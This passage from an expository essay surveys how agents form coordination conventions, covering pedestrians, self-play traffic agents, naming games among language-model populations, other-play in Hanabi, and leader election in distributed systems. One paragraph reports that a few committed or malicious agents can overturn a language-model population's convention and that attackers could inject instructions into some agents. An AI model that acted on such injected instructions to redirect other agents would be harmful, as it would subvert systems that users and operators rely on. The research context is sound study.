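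*Experimental study of the behavioural mechanisms underlying self-organization in human crowds* (Moussaïd, Helbing and colleagues, 2009) measured the preference by filming 40 volunteers in a hospital corridor in Bordeaux, 7.88 metres long and 1.75 metres wide. People had a slight preference for the right when they walked around someone standing still, and a much stronger one when two people walked towards each other.

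An encounter between two walkers can strengthen a weak preference. Suppose each walker tries the right with probability 60%, and both try again whenever they block each other. They both choose right in 36% of attempts and both choose left in 16%. Of the pairs that get past each other, about 69% (36/52) therefore pass on the right.

Moussaïd and colleagues also tracked 2,670 pedestrians in a Bordeaux shopping street. People walking in opposite directions separated into lanes and clearly preferred one side. Simulated walkers with only a small bias to the right produced a similar pattern. In *Go left or right?* (2019), walkers started from points around a circle and headed for the opposite side, so they all had to get around the same crowded centre. The symmetric layout gave them no reason to prefer either side.

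These observations fit the theory but do not prove it, because nobody recorded how the preferences began. Pedestrians may be copying the rules for cars, but Moussaïd and colleagues point out that pedestrians keep right in some parts of Britain, where cars keep left. As a stronger test, they suggest looking for side preferences in crowded places without car traffic.

### Teaching a machine the local convention

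An agent that joins an existing population only has to learn the convention already in force. Lerer and Peysakhovich (2018), in *Learning Existing Social Conventions via Observationally Augmented Self-Play*, studied this in a traffic game. Ten agents moved around a grid and could see only their own surroundings. An agent gained 1 point for reaching a goal and lost 5 for colliding with another agent. Across 20 separate self-play runs, some groups learned to drive on the left and others on the right. An agent scored lower when it was moved into a group that drove on the other side.

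Their remedy was to add a few records of how the existing drivers behave. Each record pairs a situation with the action that a driver took in it. During training, the new agent tries to maximise this sum:

reward in self-play + λ x (sum of the log-probabilities that the agent gives to the recorded actions)

λ, which was 1 in these experiments, sets how much the records count. Twenty records, two from each driver, were enough for the agent to learn the local side of the road. An agent that only imitated the same 20 records performed badly. The first agent learned to drive through self-play, so it needed the records only to choose between two equally safe sides.

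The method works because the result of self-play depends on where training starts. A convention's basin of attraction is the set of starting points that lead to it. For a simple learning rule, Lerer and Peysakhovich proved that starting from recorded behaviour never shrinks the recorded convention's basin, and that the right record enlarges it. Their proof covers games in which following a convention brings a higher reward the more closely the partner follows it. *Adversarially Guided Self-Play for Adopting Social Conventions* (2020) concludes that starting from such data can only improve the chance of learning the desired behaviour.

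Forcing agents to match the records throughout training is riskier. Lerer and Peysakhovich describe five agents that each choose A or B and earn more when more of the others make the same choice. Normally, all five settle on A or all five settle on B. If one agent must always choose A, the other four can still settle on B, a split that would not otherwise be stable. Designers can avoid this by reducing λ to zero as training proceeds.

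Some problems have far more than two possible conventions. In another experiment, a speaker used 20 symbols to tell a listener which of three landmarks to approach. There are 20 x 19 x 18 = 6,840 ways to give each landmark its own symbol. Pairs trained separately did poorly, but with a modest number of records, a new agent could work with an existing partner. Imitation alone was enough for speakers but failed badly for listeners.

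A third experiment showed that agents that learn by themselves can settle on a poor convention. Two agents could collect plants worth 1, or catch a stag worth 5 to each of them if they reached it together. Ordinary self-play never led to joint hunting, because hunting brings little reward while the partner is still unskilled. New agents given records from agents that already hunted often learned to hunt too, but Lerer and Peysakhovich had to change the rewards to produce those first hunters.

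### Conventions among language models

Language models can form a convention without records to copy. *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2024) tested this with a naming game. In each run, 24 copies of one model met in random pairs. Both members of a pair chose a letter from the same list of ten, without communicating. Each gained 100 points if the letters matched and lost 50 if they differed. The prompt showed each agent its last five encounters but did not mention a wider population or a common goal.

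Every population settled on a single letter. Three of the four models did so within 15 population rounds, a unit that adjusts for the number of agents. The oldest model, Llama-2-70b-Chat, took longer. Populations of 200 agents also reached agreement in a similar number of rounds. The models were from 2024 or earlier, so the exact speeds may not apply to current ones.

Some letters won more often than others, although the experimenters shuffled the list each time. To find the cause, Ashery and colleagues used only two letters, Q and M. Llama-3.1 agents with no history chose M 50.8% of the time, statistically indistinguishable from an even split. They almost always kept the same letter after a match and switched after a mismatch. If two mismatched agents met only each other, they would keep switching at the same time and missing each other, like pedestrians who both step aside to let the other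 pass. In the experiment, however, agents kept changing partners.

A bias appeared at the third encounter. An agent that had chosen M when its partner chose Q, then Q when its partner chose M, chose M next 84.8% of the time. If the agent were unbiased, swapping the letters in this history would make it choose Q equally often, but it did so only 45.1% of the time. Over many encounters, such differences meant that M usually became the convention. A developer who tests one agent with an empty memory would miss this bias, because it appears only after agents have interacted.

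Ashery and colleagues also tested how many agents it takes to overturn a convention. They started with a population that had agreed on one letter and added "committed" agents that always used the other. The number needed depended on the model and on which letter the population had started with. With Llama-3-70B, one committed agent in a population of 48, or 2%, could be enough. In the hardest case, with Llama-2, committed agents had to make up 67% of the population. Llama-3.1 populations abandoned the weaker letter without any committed agents. Experiments with people have supported a threshold of about 25%.

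This range makes it hard to rely on a convention just because it has lasted. A single faulty or malicious agent could change the behaviour of a population that looks settled. Ashery and colleagues warn that attackers could exploit this by injecting instructions into some of the agents.

### The cost of the first encounters

A convention gives no protection while it is still forming. If each walker in the example town meets one person per round, the average walker has about 1.9 mismatched encounters before nearly everyone keeps right. Mismatches on a pavement cause only a little awkward shuffling, and the language models in the naming game lost only points, but on a road the same number of mismatches could mean about two head-on crashes per driver.

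Agents can avoid these crashes by slowing down, but they may then never learn to pass at speed. Lerer and Peysakhovich found that their agents in the traffic game tended to learn not to move at all when they faced the full collision penalty from the start. The researchers therefore began with a low penalty and raised it gradually over the first 400,000 of 800,000 training episodes.

Developers can do this in simulation without hurting anyone, but separate simulations may produce different conventions. If five developers each train their own population, and each population is equally likely to settle on either side, all five will agree only one time in 16. A shared bias would improve the odds. The collective bias in the naming game, for instance, makes separate populations of the same model more likely to choose the same letter. But the preferred letters varied between models, so this bias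 would help less if the developers used different models.

### Populations that settle on opposite sides

People on separate continents can walk on opposite sides without trouble until they travel. Moussaïd and colleagues warn that a crowd at an international sports event may include people with different side preferences, which could slow the crowd if planners have not allowed for it.

Experience makes agents more confident, so they move faster and face greater danger. An agent with no history in the corridor should slow down. After a hundred safe passes on the right, it has good reason to expect the next agent to keep right too, so it passes at speed. If that agent comes from a population that keeps left, they collide, whereas two inexperienced agents would have been safer because both would have slowed down.

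A mixed population would eventually settle on one side after more encounters, but there would be more collisions in the meantime. A government can instead switch everyone at once, as Sweden's did in 1967 when it changed the side of the road people drive on. A newcomer can also learn the local convention before it drives at speed. In the traffic game, two observations of each local driver were enough for this, but the new agent trained on them before it entered the group. A robot that does not detect that it has entered another population's territory cannot tell that it needs new observations.

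## The case for avoiding arbitrary choices

A fixed rule or settled convention gives agents a reason to prefer one side of the corridor, but agents meeting for the first time, with no common authority or shared history, have no such reason. Research on zero-shot coordination addresses this case with the principle that an agent should choose only what any partner could also work out alone from the structure of the problem.

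### Choosing without shared labels

*"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* describes the problem from the designers' side. Several firms build agents, such as self-driving cars, that will meet in situations nobody has listed in advance. The firms cannot train their agents together or agree on what each agent should do in each situation, but they can agree on a training method, and the problem is which one to choose.

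The firms also share no labels. One firm's software may number the options from left to right and another's from right to left, so an agreement to "take option 1" would be useless. This rules out Schelling's focal points, which depend on shared labels. The agents can use only the structure of the problem, meaning which actions exist, what they lead to and what rewards they bring.

The lever game shows how much that can be worth. Two players each pull one of ten levers at the same moment, and they earn something only if they pull the same one. If every lever pays 1, they can only guess, and their expected payoff is 0.1. Now suppose one lever pays 0.9 instead. The game looks slightly worse, but the players can do much better:

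- If both guess among the nine levers that pay 1, they match one time in nine, for an expected payoff of 1/9, or about 0.11.
- If both pull the odd lever, they match every time and earn 0.9.

Both players can find the odd lever without labels because it is the only one of its kind. Choosing it beats guessing among the other nine unless it pays less than 1/9. Self-play agents do not aim for it because two agents that train together can earn more by settling on one of the other nine.

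In the corridor, "slow" is the odd lever, since it alone has no mirror image.

### The other-play objective

Other-play turns this idea into a training method. A policy is a full plan for what an agent does in each situation. Self-play looks for the pair of policies that scores highest together. Other-play looks for the pair that scores highest when a random relabelling comes between the two agents:

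π* = argmax over π of E[J(π¹, φ(π²))], with φ drawn at random from Φ

- π is a joint policy, made up of π¹ for agent 1 and π² for agent 2.
- J is the expected total payoff when two policies play together.
- Φ is the set of the problem's symmetries, including the one that changes nothing.
- φ is one symmetry from that set, with every symmetry equally likely, and E is the average over these draws.
- φ(π²) is agent 2's policy after the relabelling. If π² is "keep right" and φ swaps left and right, φ(π²) is "keep left".
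- π*, the result, is the joint policy with the highest average.

A developer can train agents to avoid arbitrary choices by changing only the training environment. At the start of each practice game, each agent receives its own random relabelling of what it sees and does. Two agents then cannot settle on "right", because half the time one agent's right is the other's left.

The corridor game has two symmetries. One changes nothing and the other swaps left and right.

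| Joint policy | Payoff without a swap | Payoff with a swap | Other-play average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both right | 1 | -10 | -4.5 |
| Both left | 1 | -10 | -4.5 |
| Both slow | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Randomizing between the actions does not raise the other-play average. If both agents follow the same policy and slow down with probability s, they both swerve with probability (1 - s)². The average is then 0.5 - 5(1 - s)², which is highest when s is 1, so other-play selects "slow". *High Entropy Regularization Leads to Symmetry-Equivariant Policies in Dec-POMDPs* (Forkel, Ruhdorfer and colleagues, 2025) analyzes a game with the same structure, in which a match scores 2, a clash scores -2 and a safe third option scores 1. Other-play also selects the safe option in that game.

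It matters that both agents follow the same policy. With separate policies, "A slows, B goes right" also averages 0.5, since one slow agent is enough to prevent a crash. But another developer's training run could reverse the roles, and then two agents that both learned to swerve might meet. Treutlein and colleagues define a more general objective that can also swap the agents' roles at random. In the corridor, both agents then get the swerving role in a quarter of the draws. This lowers the average for "A slows, B goes right" to 0.75 x 0.5 + 0.25 x (-4.5) = -0.75, so "both slow" alone has the highest average.

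The developer has to supply the list of symmetries, and small details can change it. Suppose a handrail on the right makes passing there slightly slower, so that both-right has a payoff of 0.99. Swapping left and right now changes the payoffs, so it is no longer a symmetry. Without any symmetries, other-play has the same objective as self-play, and the best policy is for both agents to keep left. If every developer's simulation includes the handrail, and training finds the best policy rather than one that is almost as good, the agents can pass at speed. But if a small error in one simulation makes the right slightly better, the agent trained there keeps right and collides with an agent that keeps left. Boutilier's ranking has the same weakness.

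### Hanabi with machines and with people

Most tests of these methods use Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see their partners' cards but not their own. On each turn, a player plays a card, discards one, or spends a hint to tell a partner which of their cards have a particular colour or number. The team tries to build five coloured stacks in order from 1 to 5, for at most 25 points, and the game ends after three wrong plays.

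Agents that train together may come to use the hint "blue" to mean "play your newest card", while agents from another training run use "red" for the same thing. The five colours are interchangeable, so there are 120 ways to relabel them, and other-play trains agents across these relabellings.

*"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* reports average scores for 12 agents per method, with four different network designs:

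| Training method | Self-play score | Cross-play score |
|---|---|---|
| Standard method | 23.97 | 2.52 |
| Standard method and other-play | 23.93 | 15.32 |
| Standard method and card prediction | 24.09 | 17.65 |
| All three | 24.06 | 22.07 |

Self-play scores barely differ between the methods. In card prediction, an agent also learns to predict whether each of its cards is ready to play. This extra task raised cross-play scores more than other-play did, so colour codes were only part of the problem.

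Other-play also left some private codes in place. One agent used a hint of any colour to tell its partner to play its fifth card. Swapping the colours does not change this code, so training across colour swaps does not discourage it.

The researchers then recruited 20 members of a board game club. Each person played one game with an other-play agent and one with a leading self-play agent, and different people played the same decks with each agent. People averaged 15.75 points with the other-play agent and 9.15 with the self-play agent. They lost all their lives in 45% of games with the other-play agent and 85% with the self-play agent. The other-play agent did better on 15 of the 20 decks and tied on two. This was a small, preliminary test from 2020, and newer methods have since passed the machine scores. But the result suggested that avoiding private codes also helps with human partners,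 even when the agent hasn't trained on human games.

### Two plans that survive every relabelling

The 2020 paper also argued that other-play is the best method the designers could agree on. Treutlein and colleagues found that this argument wrongly assumes other-play always has only one best answer, and they gave the two-stage lever game as a counterexample. In each of two rounds, two players each pull one of two levers. They gain 1 if they match and lose 1 if they don't. Before the second round, each player sees which lever the other pulled.

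In the first round they can only guess, for an expected payoff of 0. If they miss each other, they have to guess again. If they match, they have two sensible plans for the second round:

- "Repeat": both pull the same lever again.
- "Switch": both pull the other lever.

Either plan guarantees a second match if both players follow it. They match in the first round half the time, so each plan has an expected total of 0.5, the highest possible without labels. But if one player repeats and the other switches, every first-round match leads to a second-round miss, and the expected total is -0.5. If training produces each plan half the time, random pairings average 0, no better than guessing in both rounds.

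Relabelling the levers does not expose this clash. "The lever we both pulled last time" means the same thing whatever the levers are called, so the plans "repeat" and "switch" both stay the same under every symmetry. Other-play removes ties only between options that mirror each other, so it does not remove the tie between these two plans, which are equally good but not mirror images.

The best plan depends on the number of levers. With ten levers, "repeat" is the only best plan for a pair that has matched, because "switch" leaves nine levers to choose from. *Expected Return Symmetries* (Muglich, Forkel and colleagues, 2025) uses a version with three levers. There, the best plan is for both players to repeat after a match and otherwise choose the lever neither has tried, as Crawford and Haller's players did. This plan averages 4/3 matches over the two rounds.

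### Other-play with tie-breaking

Treutlein and colleagues repair the method by adding a tie-breaking rule that does not need labels. All developers agree on the rule beforehand, and then each follows these steps alone:

1. Train several policies with other-play, using a different random seed for each.
2. Let each policy play many games, and rewrite the record of each game without labels. The first action to appear becomes 0, the next new one becomes 1, and so on, and the same is done for observations and states.
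3. Feed each rewritten record into a neural network with random weights. The weights never change, and every developer uses the same ones. The network turns each record into a number.
4. Average these numbers for each policy, over many games, over random relabellings by the problem's symmetries and over the order in which the agents are listed.
5. Keep the policy with the highest average.

Suppose two players match in the first round. Under "repeat", the rewritten record of their actions is 0, 0 in both rounds. Under "switch", it is 0, 0 and then 1, 1. These records are the same whichever lever the players pulled first, so developers who use different labels still give "repeat" the same score. The network's scores don't measure which plan is better. They only have to differ between the two plans and be the same for every developer.

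The number of policies matters because a developer can keep "repeat" only if at least one of its runs learned it. Suppose half of all runs learn each plan, and the network scores "repeat" higher. Two developers who train one policy each will agree half the time. If they train two each, they will agree 62.5% of the time, and if they train eight each, more than 99% of the time.

Treutlein and colleagues proved that this method achieves the highest possible expected score in what they call the label-free coordination problem. In that problem, each developer receives the same task under randomly chosen labels, trains a team on it with the recommended method, and contributes one agent to the final game. A developer who expects the others to use the method also has no reason to use a different one. The proof requires a tie-breaking rule that always has a single winner and picks equivalent policies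 under different labels.

Tests of the method used 320 policies for each of two small games, in ten sets of 32, with 20 different random networks as tie-breakers. Ordinary other-play learned incompatible policies in separate runs. With tie-breaking, cross-play scores in both games came close to the theoretical best.

Even so, the researchers consider their own solution unsatisfactory. A random network is as arbitrary as "keep right", and agents can use it only if their developers have shared it. Zero-shot coordination was meant to show what agents can do without such agreements. In effect, the method is a fixed rule like Boutilier's ranking, though one network can break ties in many problems and needs no common names for the options. It could be useful where a central body can recommend a tie-breaker to everyone. Without such a body, developers might rely on a bias they already share, such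 as a preference for simple plans, which would favour "repeat".

The second game has three rounds, and one agent has an extra task in the last round, so the two agents are not interchangeable. If they choose different levers in the first round, they can guarantee a match in the second by having one agent change levers while the other stays. They can use the extra task to decide who changes, but whether the agent with the task should change or stay is arbitrary. Treutlein and colleagues think it would be more sensible for both to choose at random. That policy has a lower expected score under the formal definition, so no optimal method, including other-play, would learn it.

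They conclude that the definition needs to change so that developers can share general ideas about training, but not code, parameters or random seeds. They acknowledge that the line between an idea and an implementation detail is vague, and leave a precise definition to later work.

### Later training methods

Other-play needs a list of symmetries, and it does not prevent private codes that survive relabelling. *Off-Belief Learning* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2021) addresses both problems by changing how an agent interprets its partner's moves. During training, the agent acts as if all past moves were random but future moves will be sensible. A random player's hint still reveals a fact, such as that a card is green, but it cannot carry a hidden message. Hu and colleagues proved that this training can have only one result for a given starting assumption. A developer can then train a second-level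 agent, which interprets past moves as if a first-level agent had made them, and so on.

In a game that illustrates the method, Alice sees a cat or a dog and Bob has to guess which. A right guess earns the pair 10 points and a wrong one loses them 10. Alice can switch on a light, or give up 5 points to remove a barrier so that Bob sees the animal. Self-play agents use the light as a code, but half of them use the opposite code, so pairs from separate runs score either 10 or -10. Off-belief agents always remove the barrier, and score 5 with any partner trained by the same method.

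Off-belief learning helps less in the corridor, where the agents move at the same time. In a game with a single simultaneous move, there are no past actions to reinterpret, so the method is identical to self-play and can settle on either side. Hu and colleagues suggest treating one agent as if it moved first, without letting the other see its move. If B moves second, it assumes that A chose at random among left, right and slow. Swerving then has an expected payoff of (1 - 10 + 0.5)/3, or about -2.8, so B slows down. A expects B to slow, so each of A's three actions has a payoff of 0.5. The pair is safe only if both developers put the same agent first, which makes the corridor a splitting problem. Two agents that each take A's role may both swerve.

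Muglich, Schroeder de Witt and colleagues (2022), in *Equivariant Networks for Zero-Shot Coordination*, build symmetry into the agent's network instead. The network processes every relabelled version of a situation, translates each answer back into the original labels and averages the results, so swapping the colours in a situation always swaps them in the answer. Developers can apply this step even to an agent they have already trained.

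A symmetric agent can still be unsafe. Averaging a "keep right" agent's action probabilities across left and right makes it choose between them at random, which is dangerous. Averaging its estimates of each action's value works better. With a partner that keeps right, going left is worth -10, going right 1 and slowing down 0.5. After averaging, left and right are each worth -4.5, so the agent slows down.

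Muglich and colleagues (2025) removed the need for a list of symmetries. Their method trains a set of self-play policies, then searches for relabellings that turn these policies into others that score equally well, and uses those relabellings in other-play. The relabellings need not be exact symmetries. In Hanabi, 11 learned relabellings worked far better than all 120 colour swaps. The method still fails in the two-stage game with two levers, because no relabelling of actions and observations turns "repeat" into "switch".

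Forkel and colleagues made a much simpler change. Many training methods include a small bonus for unpredictable behaviour, called an entropy bonus, to keep agents exploring. The researchers raised it well above the usual level so that agents could not commit to an arbitrary choice early on. After training, each agent always takes its most probable action. The researchers proved that, with a large enough bonus, training leads to the same policy from every starting point, and that this policy treats symmetric options alike. The proof applies when the policy is a simple table of probabilities and training follows the exact gradient.

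In the corridor, the method selects "slow". If the partner swerves to each side with probability x, swerving yields 0.5 - 10x and slowing yields 0.5. Slowing is therefore the most probable action, and the final step makes the agent choose it every time.

The table compares average cross-play scores in two-player Hanabi.

| New method | Comparison in the same paper | Comparison's score | New method's score |
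|---|---|---|---|
| Equivariant networks | Other-play | 15.32 | 16.08 |
| Off-belief learning, level 4 | Other-play with card prediction | 21.77 | 23.76 |
| Expected return symmetries | Other-play with all colour swaps | 8.61 | 21.64 |
| High-entropy training | Same training with a low bonus | 15.45 | 24.45 |

The rows are not directly comparable because the papers add their methods to different training systems. Scores for other-play alone range from 8.61 to 21.77. High-entropy training set a record, with a cross-play score only 0.03 below its self-play score. It also helped larger teams. With five players, the cross-play score rose from 0.32 with the low entropy bonus to between 21 and 24 with the high one, depending on the network.

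A method that scores well in Hanabi may still fail to handle some ties. Forkel and colleagues tried a version of the cat-and-dog game in which showing Bob the animal carries a penalty of 8 but would still earn the pair 2, while quitting earns 1. Agents invent incompatible codes when the bonus is low, and when it is high, Bob guesses so unreliably during training that Alice learns to quit. In Yokai, another cooperative card game, the gap between self-play and cross-play closed only when the bonus was so high that agents could no longer learn to play well.

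High-entropy training should also fail in the original lever game. When both players choose almost at random, each ordinary lever yields about 0.1 on average and the odd lever about 0.09. The agents therefore give the ordinary levers slightly higher probabilities, and the final step picks one of those nine. Two such agents would match one time in nine, while other-play agents would earn 0.9. Muglich and colleagues note that off-belief learning also fails in their repeated game with three levers, because agents that assume a random partner choose at random themselves.

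In most of these experiments, the agents are independent only in a narrow sense. They come from separate training runs, but the runs usually share code and settings and differ only in their random seed. Forkel and colleagues went somewhat further by pairing Hanabi agents that had trained with different bonuses. These agents worked together almost perfectly if both bonuses were high and similar. They were still less independent than the agents in Treutlein and colleagues' proposal, in which each developer would write its own code from a shared idea.

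### Preparing for many kinds of partner

Another approach, called ad hoc teamwork, is to train an agent to cope with partners that do follow arbitrary conventions. The agent joins teammates it has never met, who may not have prepared for strangers. A common method is to train the agent with a varied population of partners and look for the policy that scores best on average.

In the lever game, this leads to the opposite answer. Suppose the population consists of self-play agents, each fixed on one of the nine levers that give a reward of 1. None of them pulls the odd lever, so pulling it earns nothing, while pulling any of the other nine earns 1/9 on average. Treutlein and colleagues point out that the best agent for this population learns to randomise among the nine.

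Self-play and other-play are each right for the partners they assume, so the better choice depends on how common each kind of partner is. An other-play agent earns 0.9 with another other-play agent but nothing with a self-play agent. If a share f of partners pull the odd lever and the rest are spread evenly over the other nine, the odd lever earns 0.9f and an ordinary one earns (1 - f)/9. The odd lever is better once f exceeds about 11%. A fairly small group of developers could therefore make the non-arbitrary choice worthwhile for everyone else by adopting it.

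The two approaches agree in the corridor if half of the population keeps left and half keeps right, because slowing down is then best under both. But if nearly everyone keeps right, an agent trained with that population does too, while an other-play agent still slows down and gives up half the payoff in every encounter.

The first agent depends on its training partners being typical, so it struggles if it later meets partners that keep left. *Symmetry-Breaking Augmentations for Ad Hoc Teamwork* (Hammond, Craggs and colleagues, 2024) addresses this by using the same relabellings as other-play, but to expose the agent to more conventions. During training, the method randomly relabels what the learning agent sees and does, so that a partner that keeps left sometimes appears to keep right. A few partners can then represent many conventions, and the agent learns to recognise which one its partner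 is using. In Hanabi, this raised scores with unfamiliar partners by up to 17%.

An agent can benefit from recognising a convention only if it has time to observe its partner before the choice matters. This is why Hammond and colleagues' lever game has two rounds. In the first, the agent cannot know which lever a new partner will pull, however much it has trained. By the second, it has seen the partner's previous choice and can use it.

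### When no option stands apart

The odd lever and the slow option are both unique. Some problems have no unique option, and an agent that avoids arbitrary choices can then do no better than guess. Benintendi, Ruhdorfer and colleagues (2026) study this case in *Grounded Joint-Attention Other-Play for Zero-Shot Coordination*, using a game in which two agents must pick the same card out of five. The cards differ only in colour and position, and during other-play training each agent sees its own random rearrangement of both. The agents have seven steps to deliberate before they choose.

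Other-play agents matched one time in five, as often as expected by chance, even with their training partners. Ordinary self-play agents always matched with their training partners but matched with others only as often as chance. High-entropy training did not help at any entropy bonus the researchers tried.

Benintendi and colleagues then gave each agent a view of its partner's attention, a map of the parts of the image the partner's network was focusing on. People do something similar when they follow each other's gaze. Training also rewarded the agents for focusing on the card their partner would look at next. Over the seven steps, their attention converged on one card, which they picked. They matched in 82% of games with partners from other runs and in 87% with their training partners.

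The comparison is not quite equal, because the other-play agents had no information about their partner and so could not have done better than chance. But information alone was not enough, since agents that saw their partner's attention without being trained to focus on cards still matched partners from other runs only at the rate of chance. Without other-play, they went back to private conventions, scoring perfectly in self-play and at chance in cross-play.

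The cue also helped in a foraging game on a 12 by 12 grid, where two agents had 50 steps to collect eight apples and had to pick up each apple together. Several apples were often equally good targets. The cross-play score rose from 0.229 with standard self-play training to 0.446 with shared attention, and the agents tended to head for the same apple.

The choice of card or apple is still arbitrary, but the agents make it together during the encounter instead of learning it in training. To do this, they need time to respond to each other and a signal that both can read. All the agents in these experiments had the same network design, so one agent's attention map was already in a form its partner could use. Agents from different companies would first have to agree on such a format.

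## The case for settling the tie on the spot

Agents can settle a tie when they meet by drawing at random, exchanging messages or both, even if they have no rule for the situation, no shared history and no option that stands out.

### Why identical agents cannot split

In 1980 the computer scientist Dana Angluin proved that identical machines cannot break some ties. Suppose several processors are linked in a ring and have to choose exactly one of themselves as leader. They have no names or numbers, start in the same state, and run the same deterministic program, so the same input always leads to the same action. No such program can guarantee that they choose a single leader.

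*Notes on Theory of Distributed Systems* (2020) gives a short version of the argument:

1. All the processors start in the same state, so they all send the same messages.
2. Each processor therefore receives the same messages as every other.
3. They run the same program on the same information, so they all move to the same new state.
4. The same reasoning applies to every later round. If one processor declares itself leader, all the others do so at the same moment.

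Exchanging more messages doesn't help, because identical agents send identical messages. The tie can persist even when not all the agents are alike. Itai and Rodeh's *Symmetry Breaking in Distributed Networks* describes a ring of four processors in which each one is always in the same state as the one opposite. If one declares itself leader, the one opposite does too.

Two identical deterministic agents with the same input can therefore match in the corridor, but they cannot split at a narrow gap.

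The proof assumes that the agents act in step. In practice, one robot usually arrives slightly earlier or sees a slightly different scene, and its program can use the difference. But designers cannot count on this, because the difference may be too small for both robots to detect.

### Choosing a leader at random

Random numbers can create the missing difference. Itai and Rodeh's simplest method works on a ring whose size the processors know. It proceeds in phases:

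1. If a processors are still in the running, each becomes a candidate with probability 1/a.
2. Each candidate sends a token around the ring. Every processor counts the tokens, so all of them learn how many candidates there are.
3. A single candidate becomes the leader. If there are several, only they go on to the next phase. If there are none, the same processors try again.

With two processors, each phase has a one-in-two chance of producing exactly one candidate, so the method takes two phases on average. The average rises only to about 2.44 phases for very large rings.

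No method can guarantee that the processors will finish by a fixed deadline. Such a method would have to work even when all the processors happened to draw the same numbers. They would then behave like identical deterministic machines, and Angluin's argument would apply. The draws must also be independent, because two copies of a program that start their random number generators from the same seed will draw the same numbers and stay identical.

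The processors also need to know roughly how many there are. If the ring is twice as large as they assume, its two halves could draw the same numbers, and each half could elect its own leader. Itai and Rodeh proved that without a good estimate of the ring's size, no method that always stops can keep the probability of error below a fixed limit.

Engineers can still verify a random method. In *Variations on Itai-Rodeh Leader Election for Anonymous Rings*, Fokkink and Pang designed two variants and checked them with software that explores every possible state. For rings of up to four processors, the software confirmed that each variant eventually elects a single leader with probability one. Fokkink and Pang also proved both variants correct by hand.

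### Philosophers and packets

In a classic puzzle of computer science, philosophers sit around a table with one chopstick between each pair of neighbours, and each needs both adjacent chopsticks to eat. If they all pick up the left one and wait for the right one, nobody ever eats. Four cars at a crossing are similarly deadlocked if each gives way to the car on its right.

Lehmann and Rabin (1981), in *On the Advantages of Free Choice*, proved that no deterministic rule can guarantee that identical philosophers avoid deadlock if they start alike and interact only through the chopsticks. In their solution, a hungry philosopher tosses a coin to decide which chopstick to wait for. After picking it up, the philosopher eats if the other chopstick is free, and otherwise puts the first one down and tosses again.

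Lehmann and Rabin proved that coin tosses reduce the probability of deadlock to zero, even if an adversary who knows all past tosses decides who acts next. An individual philosopher may still starve while others eat, so Lehmann and Rabin also designed a stronger version that prevents this. Similarly, a robot at a narrow gap could keep waiting while others pass through.

Computer networks use random delays to share a channel. Metcalfe and Boggs's *Ethernet* describes a network in which many computers transmit over one cable. Each computer waits until the cable is quiet before sending. This rule creates a tie when a transmission ends, because all the waiting computers start at once and their signals collide.

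The computers detect the collision, stop, and each wait a random time before trying again. The average wait doubles after every collision, so the computers spread their attempts out more when the network is busy. Researchers long disagreed about how well this works under heavy load. Song, Kwak and Miller (2003) note that some earlier studies had proved the doubling rule unstable, while others had found it stable under certain conditions.

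A collision on the cable wastes little, because the computers stop sending after a few bits. The network does not guarantee that a packet will arrive, so the computers at each end have to check for lost packets and resend them.

### What a failed attempt costs

Two agents in the corridor can each choose a side at random, and choose again whenever they mismatch. This works well if a mismatch only delays them, as when two people on a pavement step the same way and stop. They have a 1/2 chance of matching in each round, so the chance that they have not matched after ten rounds is 1/1,024, or about 0.1%.

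Now suppose that each mismatch causes a crash with probability h, and that the agents try again if they avoid one. Let C be the total probability that the encounter ends in a crash. Half the time they match at once. Otherwise, they either crash immediately or survive and face the same risk again:

C = 1/2 x [h + (1 - h) x C]

Solving for C gives C = h/(1 + h).

| Chance that one mismatch causes a crash (h) | Chance that the encounter ends in a crash |
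|---|---|
| 100% | 50% |
| 10% | 9.1% |
| 1% | 0.99% |
| 0.1% | 0.1% |

When h is small, the total risk is almost equal to h. If no crash interrupts them, the agents mismatch once on average before they match, so each encounter carries about the risk of one mismatch. Trying again settles the tie but leaves the encounter only slightly safer than a single mismatch.

With the corridor payoffs, if the agents lose nothing by taking longer, their expected payoff is 1 - 11C. This exceeds the 0.5 payoff for slowing only when C is below 1/22, which requires h to be below 1/21, or about 4.8%. In the original corridor game, h is 100%.

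Speed also limits the number of attempts. Suppose two robots approach each other from 10 metres apart at 1 metre per second each, and each attempt takes half a second. They have five seconds before they meet, enough for ten attempts. Two cars that start 100 metres apart at 25 metres per second each have two seconds, enough for four attempts, so one pair in 16 will still be mismatched when they meet. Random retries therefore suit packets much better than fast vehicles.

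Vehicles can avoid most of this risk by choosing plans at random and exchanging them in messages before acting on them. If two plans clash, the vehicles lose only the time needed to exchange new ones.

### What a message can settle

One message can settle which side each agent takes in the corridor, if it arrives before the other agent chooses. A announces "I will keep to my right", and B keeps right too. At a narrow gap, A announces "I will go first", and B waits. In both cases, the agents differ only in who spoke first.

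The agents need to interpret the message the same way. If A says only "right" and B takes this to mean B's own right, B will move left to get out of the way, and they will collide.

The agents also have to allow for lost messages. A can announce a side, then wait for B's reply before swerving, while B slows unless it has received A's announcement. If the announcement is lost, both slow, and if only the reply is lost, B swerves while A slows. Neither case leads to a collision.

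If each message arrives 90% of the time, both arrive 81% of the time, and the expected payoff is 0.81 x 1 + 0.19 x 0.5 = 0.905. A lost message causes only a delay, so messages that arrive 90% of the time are still useful, even though a guess that is right 90% of the time is not good enough for swerving. This advantage disappears where slowing down is itself dangerous.

Messages sent at the same time can recreate the tie. Suppose A announces "right" just as B announces "left". They will still mismatch if both switch to the other's choice or both keep their own. A similar tie can occur in FireWire, a standard for connecting computer equipment, when two devices send each other a request to take charge at the same moment. Each device then waits for a short or long time, chosen at random, before sending its request again.

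Two agents with incompatible plans can settle the tie in one exchange if each sends a random number with its plan and both follow the plan with the higher number. With 20-bit numbers, the chance of a match is about one in a million. TCAS units on aircraft avoid this risk by comparing their unique addresses instead.

Two agents can also coordinate by observing the same random signal, such as a number broadcast by a beacon. In *Multi-Agent Coordination via Support-Preserving Distillation*, Lee, Na and colleagues (2026) tested such a signal on a task in which two agents had to take opposite actions, but either agent could take either action. When each agent made its own random choice, they produced all four combinations of actions, including the two wrong ones. When both saw the same random signal, they concentrated on the two correct combinations without exchanging messages.

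But each agent in that test had its own network, so the agents could learn different responses to the signal. Two identical agents that saw the same signal would still act alike, as Angluin's argument implies. To act differently, they need private random draws and a way to compare them.

### Random ranks in trained teams

Patil and colleagues built this comparison of random draws into a neural network. They start from a theorem about a larger XOR game, in which n players each choose one of n actions and score only if all their choices differ. The players are identical, and each draws k random bits and announces them. The theorem states that their best chance of success equals the chance that all n strings of bits are different:

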